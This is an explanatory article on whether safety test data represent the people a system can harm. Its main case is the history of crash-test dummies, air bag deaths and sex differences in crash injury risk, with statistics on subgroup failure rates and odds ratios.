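# Auditing whether safety validation data represents the people a system will harm

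## What does it mean for a safety test to represent the people at risk?

A safety test runs a system through a limited set of cases before release so that its maker or a regulator can judge whether it will hurt people. Carmakers crash cars with instrumented dummies in the seats, and developers of AI systems test them on collections of images, patient records or written requests. The people the system later affects are far more numerous and varied than the test cases. A car that did well with two sizes of dummy will also carry 80-year-olds and people who weigh 130 kilograms, and it will pass cyclists who had no say in its purchase. Whether the good result holds for all these people depends on how well the test cases represented them, which an auditor can examine before release.

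*Validation data* are the test cases and results offered as evidence that a system is safe enough to release. The *reference population* is the people, or models of people, the testers intend the test to represent. The *population at risk* is everyone the released system could harm, including people who never use it. An audit of representation compares the reference population with the population at risk.

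How much harm a group suffers depends on its exposure and its vulnerability. *Exposure* is how often the group meets the situation in which harm can occur. *Vulnerability* is the chance or severity of harm to a member of the group in that situation. One can be high while the other is low. Ellway, Sandner and colleagues note in *Implementation of Equitable Occupant Protection in the Euro NCAP Consumer Rating Scheme* that elderly car occupants are less often among the injured than younger ones, yet run about twice the risk of injury. (Euro NCAP, the European New Car Assessment Programme, rates new cars for buyers.) Ranking groups only by their number of injuries would therefore give the elderly low priority despite their higher risk.

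Bystanders belong in the population at risk because much of the harm falls on them. "Vulnerable road users", the traffic-safety term for pedestrians, cyclists and others with no car body around them, account for over half of road deaths, according to a World Health Organization figure cited in *A Data-Driven Analysis of Vulnerable Road User Safety* (2024). A test with dummies only inside the car gives a regulator no information about those deaths. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen (2024) describe a robotaxi that struck a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path, stopped, lost track of the victim, and then dragged them while pulling over. Robotaxis can also endanger people who are not near them. Koopman and Widen count 74 incidents in which the San Francisco fire department reported robotaxis interfering with its work. Nobody has shown conclusively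 that any of those incidents injured someone, but a blocked fire engine puts whoever is waiting for it at risk.

### Overall risk and the groups inside it

In ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, risk is the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. That definition does not depend on who suffers the harm. To see what this leaves out, hold severity constant and divide the population at risk into groups. Let $p_g$ be the share of people who belong to group $g$, and $r_g$ the failure rate for that group, meaning the chance that the system harms a member. Overall risk is then

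$$R = \sum_g p_g\, r_g .$$

A test has its own mix of groups. If group $g$ supplies a share $q_g$ of the test cases, the test measures

$$R_{\text{test}} = \sum_g q_g\, r_g , \qquad R_{\text{test}} - R = \sum_g (q_g - p_g)\, r_g .$$

The mix of people in a safety test doesn't bias its result if each group's share of the test matches its share of the population, or if the system works equally well for every group. Otherwise, a test with too few people from the groups the system serves worse makes the system look safer than it is.

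Suppose group A is 98 percent of people and has a failure rate of 0.5 percent, while group B is 2 percent of people and has a failure rate of 15 percent. Overall risk is 0.98 × 0.5 + 0.02 × 15 = 0.79 percent. If the limit for release is 1 percent, the system passes. Among 100,000 people it fails 790, of whom 490 belong to A and 300 to B, so B suffers about 38 percent of the failures. The measured rate moves with the share of B in the test, though nothing about the system changes:

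| Share of B in the test | Measured failure rate | Against a 1 percent limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 percent | 0.50 percent | pass |
| 2 percent | 0.79 percent | pass |
| 5 percent | 1.23 percent | fail |
| 50 percent | 7.75 percent | fail |

The figure in the 2 percent row is correct, but it hides a group whose members fare 30 times worse than everyone else.

People disagree about whether that is a defect in the system or only an uncomfortable fact about averages. Many in the car industry would judge an automated vehicle by "positive risk balance", which roughly means that it does less harm in total than human drivers do. Koopman and Widen object that total road deaths could fall by half while pedestrian deaths double. (If pedestrians had been a fifth of the dead before, they would be four fifths afterwards.) They would define safety as meeting a set of constraints, which could include limits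 on total risk, individual risks and patterns of harm. A serious objection to their approach is that a strict limit for every group might keep a system that saves thousands of lives off the road. An auditor can ask for a *subgroup result*, a test result for one group alone, without settling this dispute, because even the 0.79 percent can't be calculated without a figure for B.

Studies that compare groups often report one ratio instead of two rates. The *risk ratio* of B to A is 15 / 0.5 = 30. The *odds ratio* uses odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not: 0.15/0.85 for B and 0.005/0.995 for A, which gives a ratio of about 35. The two ratios are nearly equal for rare outcomes. *Key Measures in Epidemiology* gives an example with risks of 1 percent and 0.1 percent, where the risk ratio is 10 and the odds ratio 10.1, and suggests 10 percent as a rough ceiling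 for treating them as the same. For common outcomes they differ widely. In a malaria trial that *Relative Measures of Association for Binary Outcomes* uses as its example, 73.8 percent of feverish people took a diagnostic test when it was subsidised and 51 percent when it was not, which gives a risk ratio of 1.45 and an odds ratio of 2.7. Crash researchers often report odds ratios, so a reader needs to know how common the injury was in the sample before interpreting one as "times as likely".

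### How a crash test arrives at an injury risk

A *crash test dummy* is an instrumented model of a human body. GAO's *Vehicle Safety* (2023), a review by the US Congress's audit office, explains how a dummy's readings are used to assess a car's safety. Sensors in places such as the head, neck and chest record acceleration, force and deflection. Separately, researchers run tests on cadavers to learn how a human body responds and which injuries result. They use those data to draw an *injury risk curve*, which gives the probability of an injury for a given force. US safety standards set limits for the dummy's readings that a car either meets or misses, and the government's consumer programme converts the readings into a star rating.

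Dummies are sized by *percentile*, the percentage of adults of one sex who are no larger. A 50th-percentile male is a mid-sized man, the body size around which the tests developed. A 5th-percentile female is smaller than about 95 percent of women, and a 95th-percentile male is larger than about 95 percent of men. The heights and weights of the adult dummies in US tests are based on decades-old data, and Americans have since grown heavier. GAO found that the average American woman, at 161 pounds, is now closer in weight to the mid-sized male dummy than to the small female one.

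*Biofidelity* is how closely a dummy or computer model matches a human body's response to a crash. WorldSID, a dummy for side impacts, scores 7.6 on an international biofidelity scale, which counts as "good", while its predecessors scored between 2.3 and 4.7. But a good overall score does not guarantee that every reading is reliable. Ellway and colleagues report that in a small number of tests, a slight change in WorldSID's arm position raised the deflection of its top rib from about 20 to 40 millimetres. On the risk curve, that increase raises the estimated risk of chest injury from 0 to 50 percent.

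Crash researchers rate the severity of injuries on the Abbreviated Injury Scale (AIS), which belongs to the Association for the Advancement of Automotive Medicine (AAAM). AAAM's *About AIS* explains that the scale classifies each injury by body region and ranks it from 1 to 6. *Abbreviated Injury Scale* lists the levels as minor, moderate, serious, severe, critical and unsurvivable. "AIS 3+", a common threshold, therefore means serious or worse. When Euro NCAP first set chest limits for the mid-sized male dummy, full marks required compression of no more than 22 millimetres, a 5 percent risk of an AIS 3+ injury. The score fell to zero at 50 millimetres, a 50 percent risk.

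The scale ranks injuries by threat to life, which can bias comparisons between groups. The surgical guide *Injury Severity Scoring* warns that these ranks are not a comprehensive measure of severity. Lower-leg injuries such as broken ankles are seldom fatal but can limit mobility for years, and women suffer them more often than men in comparable crashes. A study that counts only AIS 3+ injuries excludes moderate ones, so it misses part of the difference between the sexes.

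### Coverage, fidelity and scoring gaps

A test can fail to represent a group in ways that call for different repairs.

A *coverage gap* is a group or situation in the population at risk that has no test cases, or too few to support a conclusion. GAO found that, as of January 2023, no dummy in US government crash tests represented people with a body mass index of 30 or more, who make up over 40 percent of American adults. Carmakers own a 95th-percentile male dummy, but it represents a tall, 223-pound man and lacks the abdominal fat that changes how a seat belt sits. Situations can be missing too. None of the government's frontal tests had a dummy in the rear seat, although frontal impacts made up almost 60 percent of crashes in 2020.

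In a *fidelity gap*, the test represents the group with a stand-in that does not respond as its members do. The small female dummy in US frontal tests is essentially a scaled-down version of the mid-sized male dummy, with only minor modifications. It lacks women's wider hips and lower centre of gravity, both of which can affect how a seat belt holds the body. This kind of gap is harder to notice than missing coverage because the test record still includes a result for "female". More tests with the same dummy would make that result more precise but no more accurate for women.

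A *scoring gap* occurs when testers include a group, perhaps with an excellent stand-in, but the rules for combining results prevent that group's result from changing the pass, the rating or the release decision. In the two-group example, B's failure rate could climb from 15 to 25 percent before the total reached the 1 percent limit. The system could fail every time for a group that made up only 0.5 percent of people and still pass.

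Before 2009, Euro NCAP tested how well cars protected pedestrians but published the result as a separate rating. Just Auto, a trade news service, reported that 97 percent of the 34 models tested in a year earned four or five stars for protecting adult occupants, but no manufacturer earned four for protecting pedestrians. In February 2009 Euro NCAP merged the results into one overall rating. This narrowed the gap but did not close it, because the rating was a weighted sum in which a high score in one area could offset a low score in another. According to Euro NCAP's *New rating to play starring role in improving car safety* (2009), four of the first six cars rated under the new scheme won five stars, although five of the six "failed to impress on pedestrian protection". The exception, the Subaru Impreza, got four stars overall.

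A test result left out of the main score may still improve safety. In the United States, the star ratings cover frontal impact, side impact and rollover. Pedestrian protection gets only a pass/fail check mark on the website of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the road-safety regulator, and NHTSA's *New Car Assessment Program (NCAP) Notice* (2025) delayed the check mark until model year 2027. Carmakers complained that a check mark gives them little reason to make incremental improvements. NHTSA replied that check marks had worked before: about 6 percent of vehicles met its criteria for forward collision warning in 2011, and 92 percent did in 2023. That rise is encouraging, but cheaper sensors may explain some of it, and a warning system is easier to advertise to buyers than a softer bonnet that protects pedestrians.

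### Why census shares are not enough

Making the test match the country's population does not solve this problem. Such a test would meet the usual definition of a representative sample, which *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) gives as one that contains key characteristics in similar proportion to the population. But a test in exact census proportions is the 2 percent row of the table, where the system passes and B still fares just as badly. It also yields very little evidence about B. A hundred cases would include two people from B, and the system would handle both without a failure about 72 percent of the time.

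A census also counts residents, but what matters is who encounters the hazard. If members of B encounter it three times as often as members of A, they make up 5.8 percent of the encounters, overall risk rises to 1.34 percent, and the same system breaks the limit. A census also omits many of the traits that decide who gets hurt. It does not record seat position, for example, and most people do not sit in either of the two positions that US crash tests use. No statistical office publishes how many people wear yellow, but Koopman and Widen suggest that a vision system trained on too few people in yellow clothing might not recognise a construction worker in yellow as a person.

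A tester who has a sound failure rate for each group can put the population's shares into the formula afterwards, so the test's shares don't strictly have to match the population's either. The tester can therefore include extra cases from small groups.

So "representative" means little until someone states what the sample represents and for what purpose. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard, in *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (2022), take up an old recommendation by the statisticians Kruskal and Mosteller that the term should always come with an account of how the sample was drawn. Chasalow and Levy, in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (2021), point out that in machine learning the word may describe how a subset relates to the original dataset, not how that dataset relates to the world outside. Developers commonly test on a random part of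 their data, which closely resembles the rest, but if the data contain nobody from B, neither does the test. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* concludes that it is impossible to demonstrate that a sample represents the population at risk when nobody knows that population's make-up.

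## How did crash tests come to be built around one male body?

Until 2000, the US standard for frontal crash protection specified only dummies the size of a mid-sized man for its crash tests. The reasons were partly legal. According to NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection* (2000), the agency published its first notice about air bags in 1969. Because few Americans wore seat belts, it later ordered carmakers to install restraints that would work without any action by the occupant. Chrysler challenged the order in court. The judges upheld it but directed the agency to specify the test dummy more precisely to make the test more objective.

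For a test to be objective in this sense, two laboratories that crash the same model of car should get the same result. That requires a dummy with an exact published specification that is strong enough to withstand repeated crashes. NHTSA wrote the first one into its regulations in the 1970s, and each additional size required another long project. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection* (1998) proposed adding smaller dummies but left out a large male one because its development was not far enough along. The need for precision probably kept the number of dummies low, but it doesn't explain why the first one was male.

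The Hybrid III, the design behind most later frontal-crash dummies, also began as a mid-sized man, as NHTSA notes. *Description and Performance of the Hybrid III*, a paper by Saul, Pritz and colleagues on the child and small female versions, lists the man's weight as 171.3 pounds (78 kilograms) and his estimated standing height as 68.7 inches (174 centimetres). In the frontal tests, this dummy sat with the seat in the middle of its track, and the seat position turned out to matter as much as the dummy's size.

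### From cadavers to a pass mark

Researchers can't crash living people until their bones break, so they collect injury data indirectly, from volunteers, cadavers and animals. *Development of Improved Injury Criteria for the Assessment of Advanced Automotive Restraint* (Eppinger, Sun and colleagues, 1999) describes the limits of each source. Volunteers, often military personnel, take part only at forces too low to hurt them. Cadavers show fractures, but they have no muscle tension and their tissue has begun to degrade. Animals have living tissue, but their anatomy differs from that of humans.

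Eppinger and colleagues studied chest injuries by analysing 71 sled tests in which cadavers sat in the driver's position, with various combinations of belt, air bag and padding, and underwent speed changes of 23 to 56 kilometres an hour. Instruments recorded spinal acceleration and chest compression, and examiners then looked for broken ribs and torn tissue. The cadavers had a mean age of 60 and a mean weight of about 70 kilograms. Roughly seven in ten were men, so the human evidence did include women, even though the dummy was male.

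Engineers use other experiments to determine how a dummy should respond. They record how human heads, necks and chests react to a standard blow and draw a band around the typical result, and the dummy's response should stay roughly within it. The fit is never perfect, because human bone breaks while a dummy has to withstand repeated violent impacts. Saul and colleagues judged the fit of the newer dummies by criteria they themselves call subjective.

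The mismatch between a dummy and a person can be large. Eppinger and colleagues report computer simulations of an air bag striking a driver who is too close to it. The Hybrid III dummy's neck registered a backward bending moment of 173 newton metres, while a model with human stiffness registered 72. The researchers cited this result to support a critical value of 125 newton metres for the dummy, about twice an earlier figure of 57 from human tests. A limit on a dummy's readings therefore can't be read directly as what a person can bear.

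To draw an injury risk curve, researchers sort the experiments by whether an injury of a given severity occurred and fit the curve to the results. For the head, the reading is the head injury criterion, or HIC:

$$\mathrm{HIC} = \max_{t_1,t_2}\left[(t_2-t_1)\left(\frac{1}{t_2-t_1}\int_{t_1}^{t_2} a(t)\,dt\right)^{2.5}\right]$$

Here $a$ is the acceleration of the head in multiples of gravity (g), and time is in seconds. The calculation uses the interval of the crash that gives the highest score, up to a maximum length of 36 milliseconds in the older rule and 15 in the newer one. Because of the exponent, a short, violent blow scores higher than a longer, gentler one that changes the head's speed by the same amount. An average of about 74 g over 15 milliseconds gives a HIC of 700.

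The risk curve for skull fracture comes from 54 head impacts:

$$P(\text{fracture}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln(\mathrm{HIC}) - 6.96}{0.85}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. At a HIC of 700, the limit in the 2000 rule, the risk is 31 percent. The previous limit of 1,000 falls at about 47 percent on the same curve. A car can pass, then, while its dummy registers a substantial risk of a broken skull.

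Choosing the point on the curve is a policy decision, and regulators have considered more than biology. In 1986 the agency rejected a shorter interval for HIC partly because it would have cut the failure rate in existing tests from 46 to 35 percent.

The statistical method matters too. The criterion for the neck, called Nij, adds the force along the neck to the bending moment, after dividing each by a critical value for the dummy:

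$$N_{ij} = \frac{F}{F_{\text{crit}}} + \frac{M}{M_{\text{crit}}} \le 1$$

With the critical values proposed for the mid-sized man in 1999, a pull of 1,000 newtons together with a backward bending moment of 50 newton metres gives a score of 1,000/4,500 + 50/125 = 0.62, which is a pass. The idea of adding the two loads came from experiments in which researchers fired air bags at young pigs and at a dummy of a three-year-old child in matching positions. From these experiments, a carmakers' association calculated that a score of 1 meant a 5 percent risk of injury, while Eppinger and colleagues, who worked for the regulator, calculated 22 percent. There is good reason to prefer the higher figure, because the regulator's method used all the data points, while the association's used only the lowest reading with an injury and the highest without one.

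### Scaling the man up and down

In 1987 the US Centers for Disease Control gave Ohio State University a contract to develop small female and large male dummies from the Hybrid III. Mertz, Irwin and colleagues describe the method in *Size, Weight and Biomechanical Impact Response Requirements for Adult Size Small Female*. They took the lengths and weights of body segments from surveys of American adults. They produced most of the remaining design by shrinking or enlarging the Hybrid III's drawings while keeping its density. They also scaled the target responses for the head, neck, chest and knee. The resulting family had no mid-sized female dummy. The small female stands 59 inches (150 centimetres) and weighs 108.7 pounds (49 kilograms), and the large male stands 73.4 inches (186 centimetres) and weighs 223 pounds (101 kilograms).

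Scaling treats two bodies as the same object in different sizes. Let $\lambda$ be the ratio of their lengths. If their tissue is equally strong, the force a body part can bear is proportional to its cross-section, and so to $\lambda^2$, while the bending moment it can bear is proportional to $\lambda^3$. The small female dummy's neck has a circumference of 304 millimetres and the mid-sized male's 383, so $\lambda$ is 0.794. The smaller neck should then tolerate 63 percent of the force and 50 percent of the bending moment that the larger neck can.

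For acceleration, the result is the reverse. Mass shrinks with $\lambda^3$ but strength only with $\lambda^2$, so in theory a smaller body tolerates a higher acceleration, by a factor of $1/\lambda$. Carmakers who scaled the chest limit by size alone arrived at 73 g for the small woman, compared with 60 g for the mid-sized man. NHTSA rejected the higher limit and kept 60 g for both, reasoning that the older women most at risk have weaker bones. That was a sensible precaution, but nobody had measured how much weaker bones should lower the limit. Eppinger and colleagues state that no data were available to compare the stiffness and strength of women's body structures with men's.

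| Limit in the 2000 rule | Mid-sized male | Small female | Basis of the female limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIC over 15 milliseconds | 700 | 700 | Same limit, because the original skulls came from both sexes |
| Chest acceleration | 60 g | 60 g | Same limit, as an allowance for weaker bone |
| Chest compression | 63 mm | 52 mm | Scaled from the male limit |
| Force along the thigh bone | 10 kN | 6.8 kN | Scaled from the male limit |

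Scaling by size leaves out every other difference between the bodies, such as hip shape, and assumes that bone and ligament have the same material properties in all adults. For children, however, Irwin and Mertz adjusted the Hybrid III's target responses for lower bone stiffness as well as for size and mass, in *Biomechanical Basis for the CRABI and Hybrid III Child Dummies*.

Scaling can give wrong values even between bodies that differ mostly in size. When Eppinger and colleagues scaled the neck values up from the three-year-old dummy, they got a critical force of 6,170 newtons for the mid-sized man, but experiments on human necks suggested 3,300 to 4,500. They proposed 4,500 instead, an estimate for men in their early thirties. For the small woman they proposed 3,370, interpolated between the values for the man and a six-year-old child.

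The way engineers checked the finished dummy was also circular. Saul and colleagues lacked enough data on small women, so they compared the small female dummy's responses with target bands scaled from the male's. A dummy that meets those targets is a good miniature of the Hybrid III, but it is a good model of a small woman only if the scaling is right, which the comparison did not test. This is a clear example of the fidelity gap. The gap matters less for some hazards, largely including the air bag, because a person's size and distance from the danger matter more than anatomical detail.

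### The air bag deaths

An air bag has to fill the space in front of an occupant before the occupant moves into it, and its force is greatest as it begins to inflate. If a person is already against the cover, the cover can hit them as it bursts open, or the bag can hit their head and neck as it unfolds. The frontal standard had no test for this. In its main test of protection for unbelted occupants, a car hit a rigid barrier at up to 30 miles an hour (48 km/h), with the mid-sized male dummy sitting well back from the bag. The criteria for passing that test did not include neck injury.

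Regulators and carmakers had known of the danger for years. According to NHTSA, the 1977 rule on automatic restraints discussed it, and reports from 1981 describe inflators with two power levels that a contractor had built to avoid harming children near the dashboard. In 1984 the government named possible remedies, including sensors for an occupant's weight or position. The rule it issued that year allowed carmakers to use these remedies but did not require it, and they mostly did not do so until the late 1990s. Meanwhile, in 1991, Congress ordered air bags for all new cars and light trucks by the end of the decade. Engineers already knew what an audit of the test population would have found here, but there was no test that a car could fail for harming someone close to the bag.

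By 1 April 2000 the agency had confirmed that air bags had killed 158 people (92 children, 60 drivers and 6 adult passengers), and it was investigating another 38 deaths. Most of the crashes were at fairly low speed, and the victims would probably have survived without the air bag. The agency also estimated that air bags had saved 5,303 people since 1986, or about 34 for each confirmed death.

That ratio varied widely between groups. Among drivers, air bags saved 4,496 people and killed 60, or about 75 to 1. Among front passengers, they saved 807 and killed 98, or about 8 to 1. The balance was even worse for young children. The agency saw no sign that children up to about six would lose any benefit if the bag were switched off. Young children, the group with the most air bag deaths, seem to have gained little or nothing from air bags, even though the overall ratio looked excellent.

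According to NHTSA, what the people killed had in common was being very close to the air bag when it began to inflate, "not their height, weight, gender, or age." Eighteen of the children were infants in rear-facing seats, which put their heads right in front of the bag. Almost all the other children were unrestrained or using a restraint incorrectly, and most slid forward as the driver braked. Not wearing a belt also explains many of the drivers' deaths, but at least 18 of the 60 drivers were wearing a lap and shoulder belt properly.

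Body size affects where a driver sits, so tracing the cause to the victims' position does not by itself defend the old test. Short drivers move the seat forward to reach the pedals, and according to the 1998 proposal, the drivers at greatest risk were most likely to be small women. In another notice, NHTSA said that very small women appeared to be the largest group of drivers who might be unable to sit at a safe distance even with a belt on. It added that a small woman might also suffer worse injuries than an unbelted man of average size.

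Crash tests support the emphasis on distance. NHTSA's *High Speed Unbelted Test Requirement of FMVSS No. 208* (2000) describes a 30 mph test of a 1999 Acura RL with an unbelted small female dummy in the driver's seat. With the seat fully forward, the neck score was 1.29, a failure. Moving the seat back three inches lowered the score to 0.74, a pass, with the same dummy in the same model of car. Adding a small female dummy in the middle seat position might therefore have missed much of the problem.

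The fully forward position is arguably too severe. In one Ford model, the three-inch shift put the dummy at about the distance that real drivers of its height choose. The forward position is closer to a worst case than to typical behaviour. Testing near the worst case seems right for a device that kills the people nearest to it, provided nobody mistakes the result for the average small woman's risk.

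### Redesign first, new dummies later

The first large improvement came while the test dummy was still the mid-sized male. In March 1997 the agency gave carmakers a temporary alternative to the unbelted barrier crash. They could put the car on a sled that reproduced a crash's deceleration without hitting anything, which was a cheaper and less stringent test. The agency wanted to let companies weaken their air bags quickly, and many did. On average, pressure rose about 22 percent more slowly in the driver's air bag in 1998 models than in 1997 models, and about 14 percent more slowly in the passenger's. Carmakers had also begun setting the driver's bag deeper in the steering wheel and changing how bags were folded.

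To measure the effect of the air bag redesign, NHTSA compared the first 27 months on the road for 1998 models with the same period for 1996 and 1997 models. Deaths caused by air bags fell from 1.43 to 0.48 per million registered vehicles, a drop of 66 percent. Using equal periods made exposure comparable, but the newer cars were on the road later, after publicity and warning labels had changed how people rode. In records of fatal crashes involving cars with passenger air bags, the share of infants and toddlers in the back seat rose from about 70 percent in 1995 to about 90 percent in 1999. More people were also wearing seat belts, and some short drivers had moved their seats back. The agency credited both the redesign and changes in behaviour, but did not estimate how much each contributed. The 2000 rule did not yet exist, so it could not have caused any of the drop.

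In 1998 Congress ordered the agency to improve protection for occupants of different sizes while minimising the danger air bags posed to children and others. The resulting rule of May 2000 added dummies of a small woman, a six-year-old, a three-year-old and a one-year-old to the existing mid-sized male dummy.

Some of the new tests measure the harm an air bag can do. To test the driver's bag, testers place the small female dummy against the steering wheel of a stationary car, with its chin on the air bag cover or the upper rim, and fire the bag. For the passenger's bag, a carmaker can show either that it inflates gently enough for a child dummy leaning on the dashboard or that it switches off when a child is in the seat. Testers check the switch with child dummies in child seats and with unrestrained ones sitting, kneeling, standing or lying down. Carmakers may not switch off the driver's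 bag merely because the driver is small, since small drivers benefit from it. The rule also allowed for systems that switch a bag off only while someone is too close, though no workable test for them existed yet.

Other tests measure protection and now use both adult dummies. The small female dummy sits with the seat fully forward. It is belted in barrier crashes at up to 30 mph and unbelted at up to 25 mph (40 km/h). It is also belted in a crash at up to 25 mph in which only one side of the car's front hits a soft barrier. This kind of crash slows the car gradually at first, and some air bags fired so late that a short driver had already reached the steering wheel.

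Tests with the new dummies found failures that tests with the old one had missed. The agency crashed fourteen 1998 and 1999 models at 30 mph with unbelted mid-sized male dummies, and the driver's dummy met every limit in 12 of them. It then repeated the test on seven of the models with small female dummies, and only three met every limit in both front seats. The 1999 Dodge Intrepid passed with the male dummies but failed on both sides with the female ones. The seat position changed along with the dummy, so these results can't show how much of the difference was due to body size. In separate tests with a small female dummy against the steering wheel, 4 of 11 models passed.

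The top speed for the unbelted test caused the sharpest dispute. Several consumer and safety groups wanted to keep it at 30 mph, while carmakers, air bag suppliers and the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, wanted 25. A crash at 30 mph carries 44 percent more energy than one at 25, and carmakers said the higher speed could force them to go back to powerful air bags. General Motors said an unbelted mid-sized man does better with a deep air bag, while a small woman close to the wheel suffers less force on the neck with a shallow one.

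Two vehicles in the agency's tests suggested that the conflict might be easier to resolve than it seemed. A Saturn SL1, a small car, and a Ford Econoline van passed the 30 mph test with both adult dummies and also passed the driver's out-of-position tests, though no rule had required their makers to achieve this. But two models are weak evidence about the whole market, and the agency chose 25 mph as an interim limit. It estimated that if carmakers did only the minimum at the lower speed, 248 to 413 more people could die each year, with larger occupants especially exposed. It thought carmakers were unlikely to do this, and it preferred the option with the least uncertainty for those whom air bags had endangered most, mainly children and short women. That choice required a judgement about whose risk should count for more when the evidence is incomplete, which better dummies could not have settled.

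Carmakers had to phase in the new tests between September 2003 and September 2006. The agency estimated that fully reliable versions of the new technology would have prevented 95 percent of the known air bag deaths in low-speed crashes. It still had no suitable dummy for children aged 7 to 12, and the standard still did not include a large male dummy. Starting in 2007, the belted barrier test would rise to 35 mph, but only for the mid-sized male dummy. The agency had too little information on whether cars could pass at that speed with the small female dummy, so it planned to run those tests and then propose the same requirement for that dummy.

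## How much of women's higher injury risk comes from the tests?

Women suffer more injuries than men in similar crashes. There is good evidence that they suffer moderate injuries more often, above all to the legs and feet, but much less evidence about how much of that difference arose because carmakers tested mainly with a male dummy for decades. Consumer Reports' *Crash Test Bias*, a popular article, argues that the tests caused the difference. It cites findings that women are 17 percent more likely than men to die in a crash and have 73 percent higher odds of injury in a frontal crash. Both figures come from serious research, but neither research team measured the effect of the dummy.

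### Injuries in comparable crashes

US investigators examine about 4,000 police-reported crashes a year in detail, and most of the research below draws on their records. Researchers usually analyse them with logistic regression:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_F F + \beta_1 X_1 + \dots + \beta_k X_k$$

Here $p$ is the chance of a given injury, $F$ is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man, and each $X$ is another factor that affects the outcome, such as age or the car's change in speed during the crash. The odds ratio for sex, $e^{\beta_F}$, compares a woman's odds of the injury with those of a man who has the same value for every $X$, so its meaning depends on which factors the researchers include.

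*Vulnerability of female drivers involved in motor vehicle crashes* (Bose, Segui-Gomez and Crandall, 2011) compared belted drivers in US crashes from 1998 to 2008. In comparable crashes, a woman's odds of severe injury were 47 percent higher than a man's, with a 95 percent confidence interval (roughly the range of true values that fit the data) of 28 to 70 percent. The trade magazine Safety+Health reported this under the headline *Women twice as likely to be injured in motor vehicle crashes*, although the article itself gave the 47 percent figure.

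Forman, Poplin and colleagues (2019), in *Automobile injury trends in the contemporary fleet*, studied belted occupants in frontal crashes from 1998 to 2015. They controlled for change in speed, age, height, body mass index and whether the car was from model year 2009 or later. Their analysis of more than 31,000 people is the source of the 73 percent figure for serious injury, as Samarrai (2019) reported in *Study* for the University of Virginia. The difference was largest in the legs. The sample excluded women past the first trimester of pregnancy.

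Two crashes with the same change in speed can still differ in other ways, such as whether a small car hit another small car or a pickup truck. Brumbelow and Jermakian (2021) tried to remove such differences in *Injury risks and crashworthiness benefits for females and males*. They work at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which crash-tests and rates cars for American buyers. In their full sample of frontal crashes with belted drivers, women's odds of a moderate or worse injury were about three times men's, and their odds of a serious injury were about twice men's. The researchers then kept only crashes in which a front air bag had deployed and that were "compatible", meaning single-vehicle crashes and collisions in which a difference in size or weight would have mattered little. In these crashes, the odds ratio for moderate or worse injuries fell to 2.23 (interval 1.42 to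 3.51). For serious injuries other than to the arms and legs, it was 0.98 (0.56 to 1.7).

IIHS's *Vehicle choice, crash differences help explain greater injury risks for women* (2021) reported that the differences had "mostly disappeared" in similar crashes. That fits the serious injuries but overstates the change in moderate injuries, where restricting the sample cut women's excess odds by about two fifths, from about 200 percent to 123 percent. Even for serious injuries, the interval of 0.56 to 1.7 is too wide to show that the sexes fare equally, and it includes the 1.47 that Bose and colleagues found. Women's odds of a moderate leg injury were still more than two and a half times men's. In side crashes, none of the differences between the sexes was statistically significant.

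*Sex-Based Differences in Odds of Motor Vehicle Crash Injury Outcomes* (Craig, Atwood and colleagues, 2026), by NHTSA researchers, is the broadest comparison. It covers crashes from 2000 to 2022 and includes many people whom other studies excluded, such as rear passengers and those without a seat belt. The researchers modeled 25 kinds of injury in each of six categories of crash, using up to 23 variables in each of the 150 models. Women had significantly higher odds of injury in 39 models and men in none. In the other 111 the difference was not significant, though the estimate was higher for women in 81 and for men in 30.

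If men and women had the same injury risk and the statistical tests were independent, chance would produce seven or eight significant results out of 150, split between the sexes. Instead, 39 showed higher risk for women and none showed higher risk for men, which is not luck. But the models overlap heavily, so the 39 results represent far fewer than 39 separate findings. For example, a broken ankle in a frontal crash counts as an ankle injury, a lower-limb injury and a moderate injury overall, and then counts again in the category that combines several crash types.

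The next table gives results for frontal crashes by severity. The percentages are calculated from the weighted counts in Craig and colleagues' report, with no controls applied.

| Injury in a frontal crash, age 13 and over | Men | Women | Odds ratio after controls, women to men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate or worse | 6.2 percent | 7.4 percent | 1.46 (1.18 to 1.81) |
| Serious or worse | 2.5 percent | 2.3 percent | 1.16 (0.94 to 1.45) |
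| Severe or worse | 0.89 percent | 0.64 percent | 1.03 (0.68 to 1.56) |
| Fatal | 0.44 percent | 0.24 percent | 0.82 (0.64 to 1.05) |

Before controls, men in these crashes die almost twice as often as women, and their crashes tend to be worse. In *BMI and Risk of Serious Upper Body Injury Following Motor Vehicle Crashes*, a 2010 comparison of about 11,000 drivers, men had larger changes in speed, wore seat belts less often, and had more rollovers and more crashes involving alcohol. They also drove heavier vehicles, which protected them. Controlling for belt use and how severe the crash was therefore raises women's estimated disadvantage, while controlling for the weight of the two vehicles lowers it.

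In frontal crashes, the clearest differences between women and men are in injuries below the hip. Craig and colleagues found that women had higher odds of a moderate or worse injury to the lower limb as a whole (odds ratio 1.62, interval 1.17 to 2.24), the lower leg (1.44, 1.00 to 2.08) and the foot and ankle (2.28, 1.23 to 4.21). Women also had higher odds of a moderate or worse head injury (1.33, 1.09 to 1.62). Their estimated odds of a serious head injury were lower than men's (0.81), but the interval of 0.53 to 1.25 is also consistent with higher odds.

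These ratios are lower than those from Forman's team, which Craig and colleagues give as 2.4 for moderate or worse injuries and 3.8 for the ankle. Seat belt use explains little of the gap. When Craig and colleagues restricted their model of front, side and rear impacts to belted people, the odds ratio for moderate or worse injuries rose only from 1.39 to 1.47.

Missing data probably matter more. The records lacked at least one variable for about 68 percent of people, and the change in speed for 47 percent. Craig and colleagues filled each gap with a value from a similar case, and did this ten times to capture the uncertainty it adds. Without the filled-in values, the odds ratio for moderate or worse injuries was 1.85 instead of 1.39, and for the foot and ankle it was 4.22 instead of 2.17. The method relies on an assumption about why data are missing, which the researchers acknowledge they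 cannot test. So it is fairly certain that women break more ankles, but the size of the difference is uncertain by a factor of about two.

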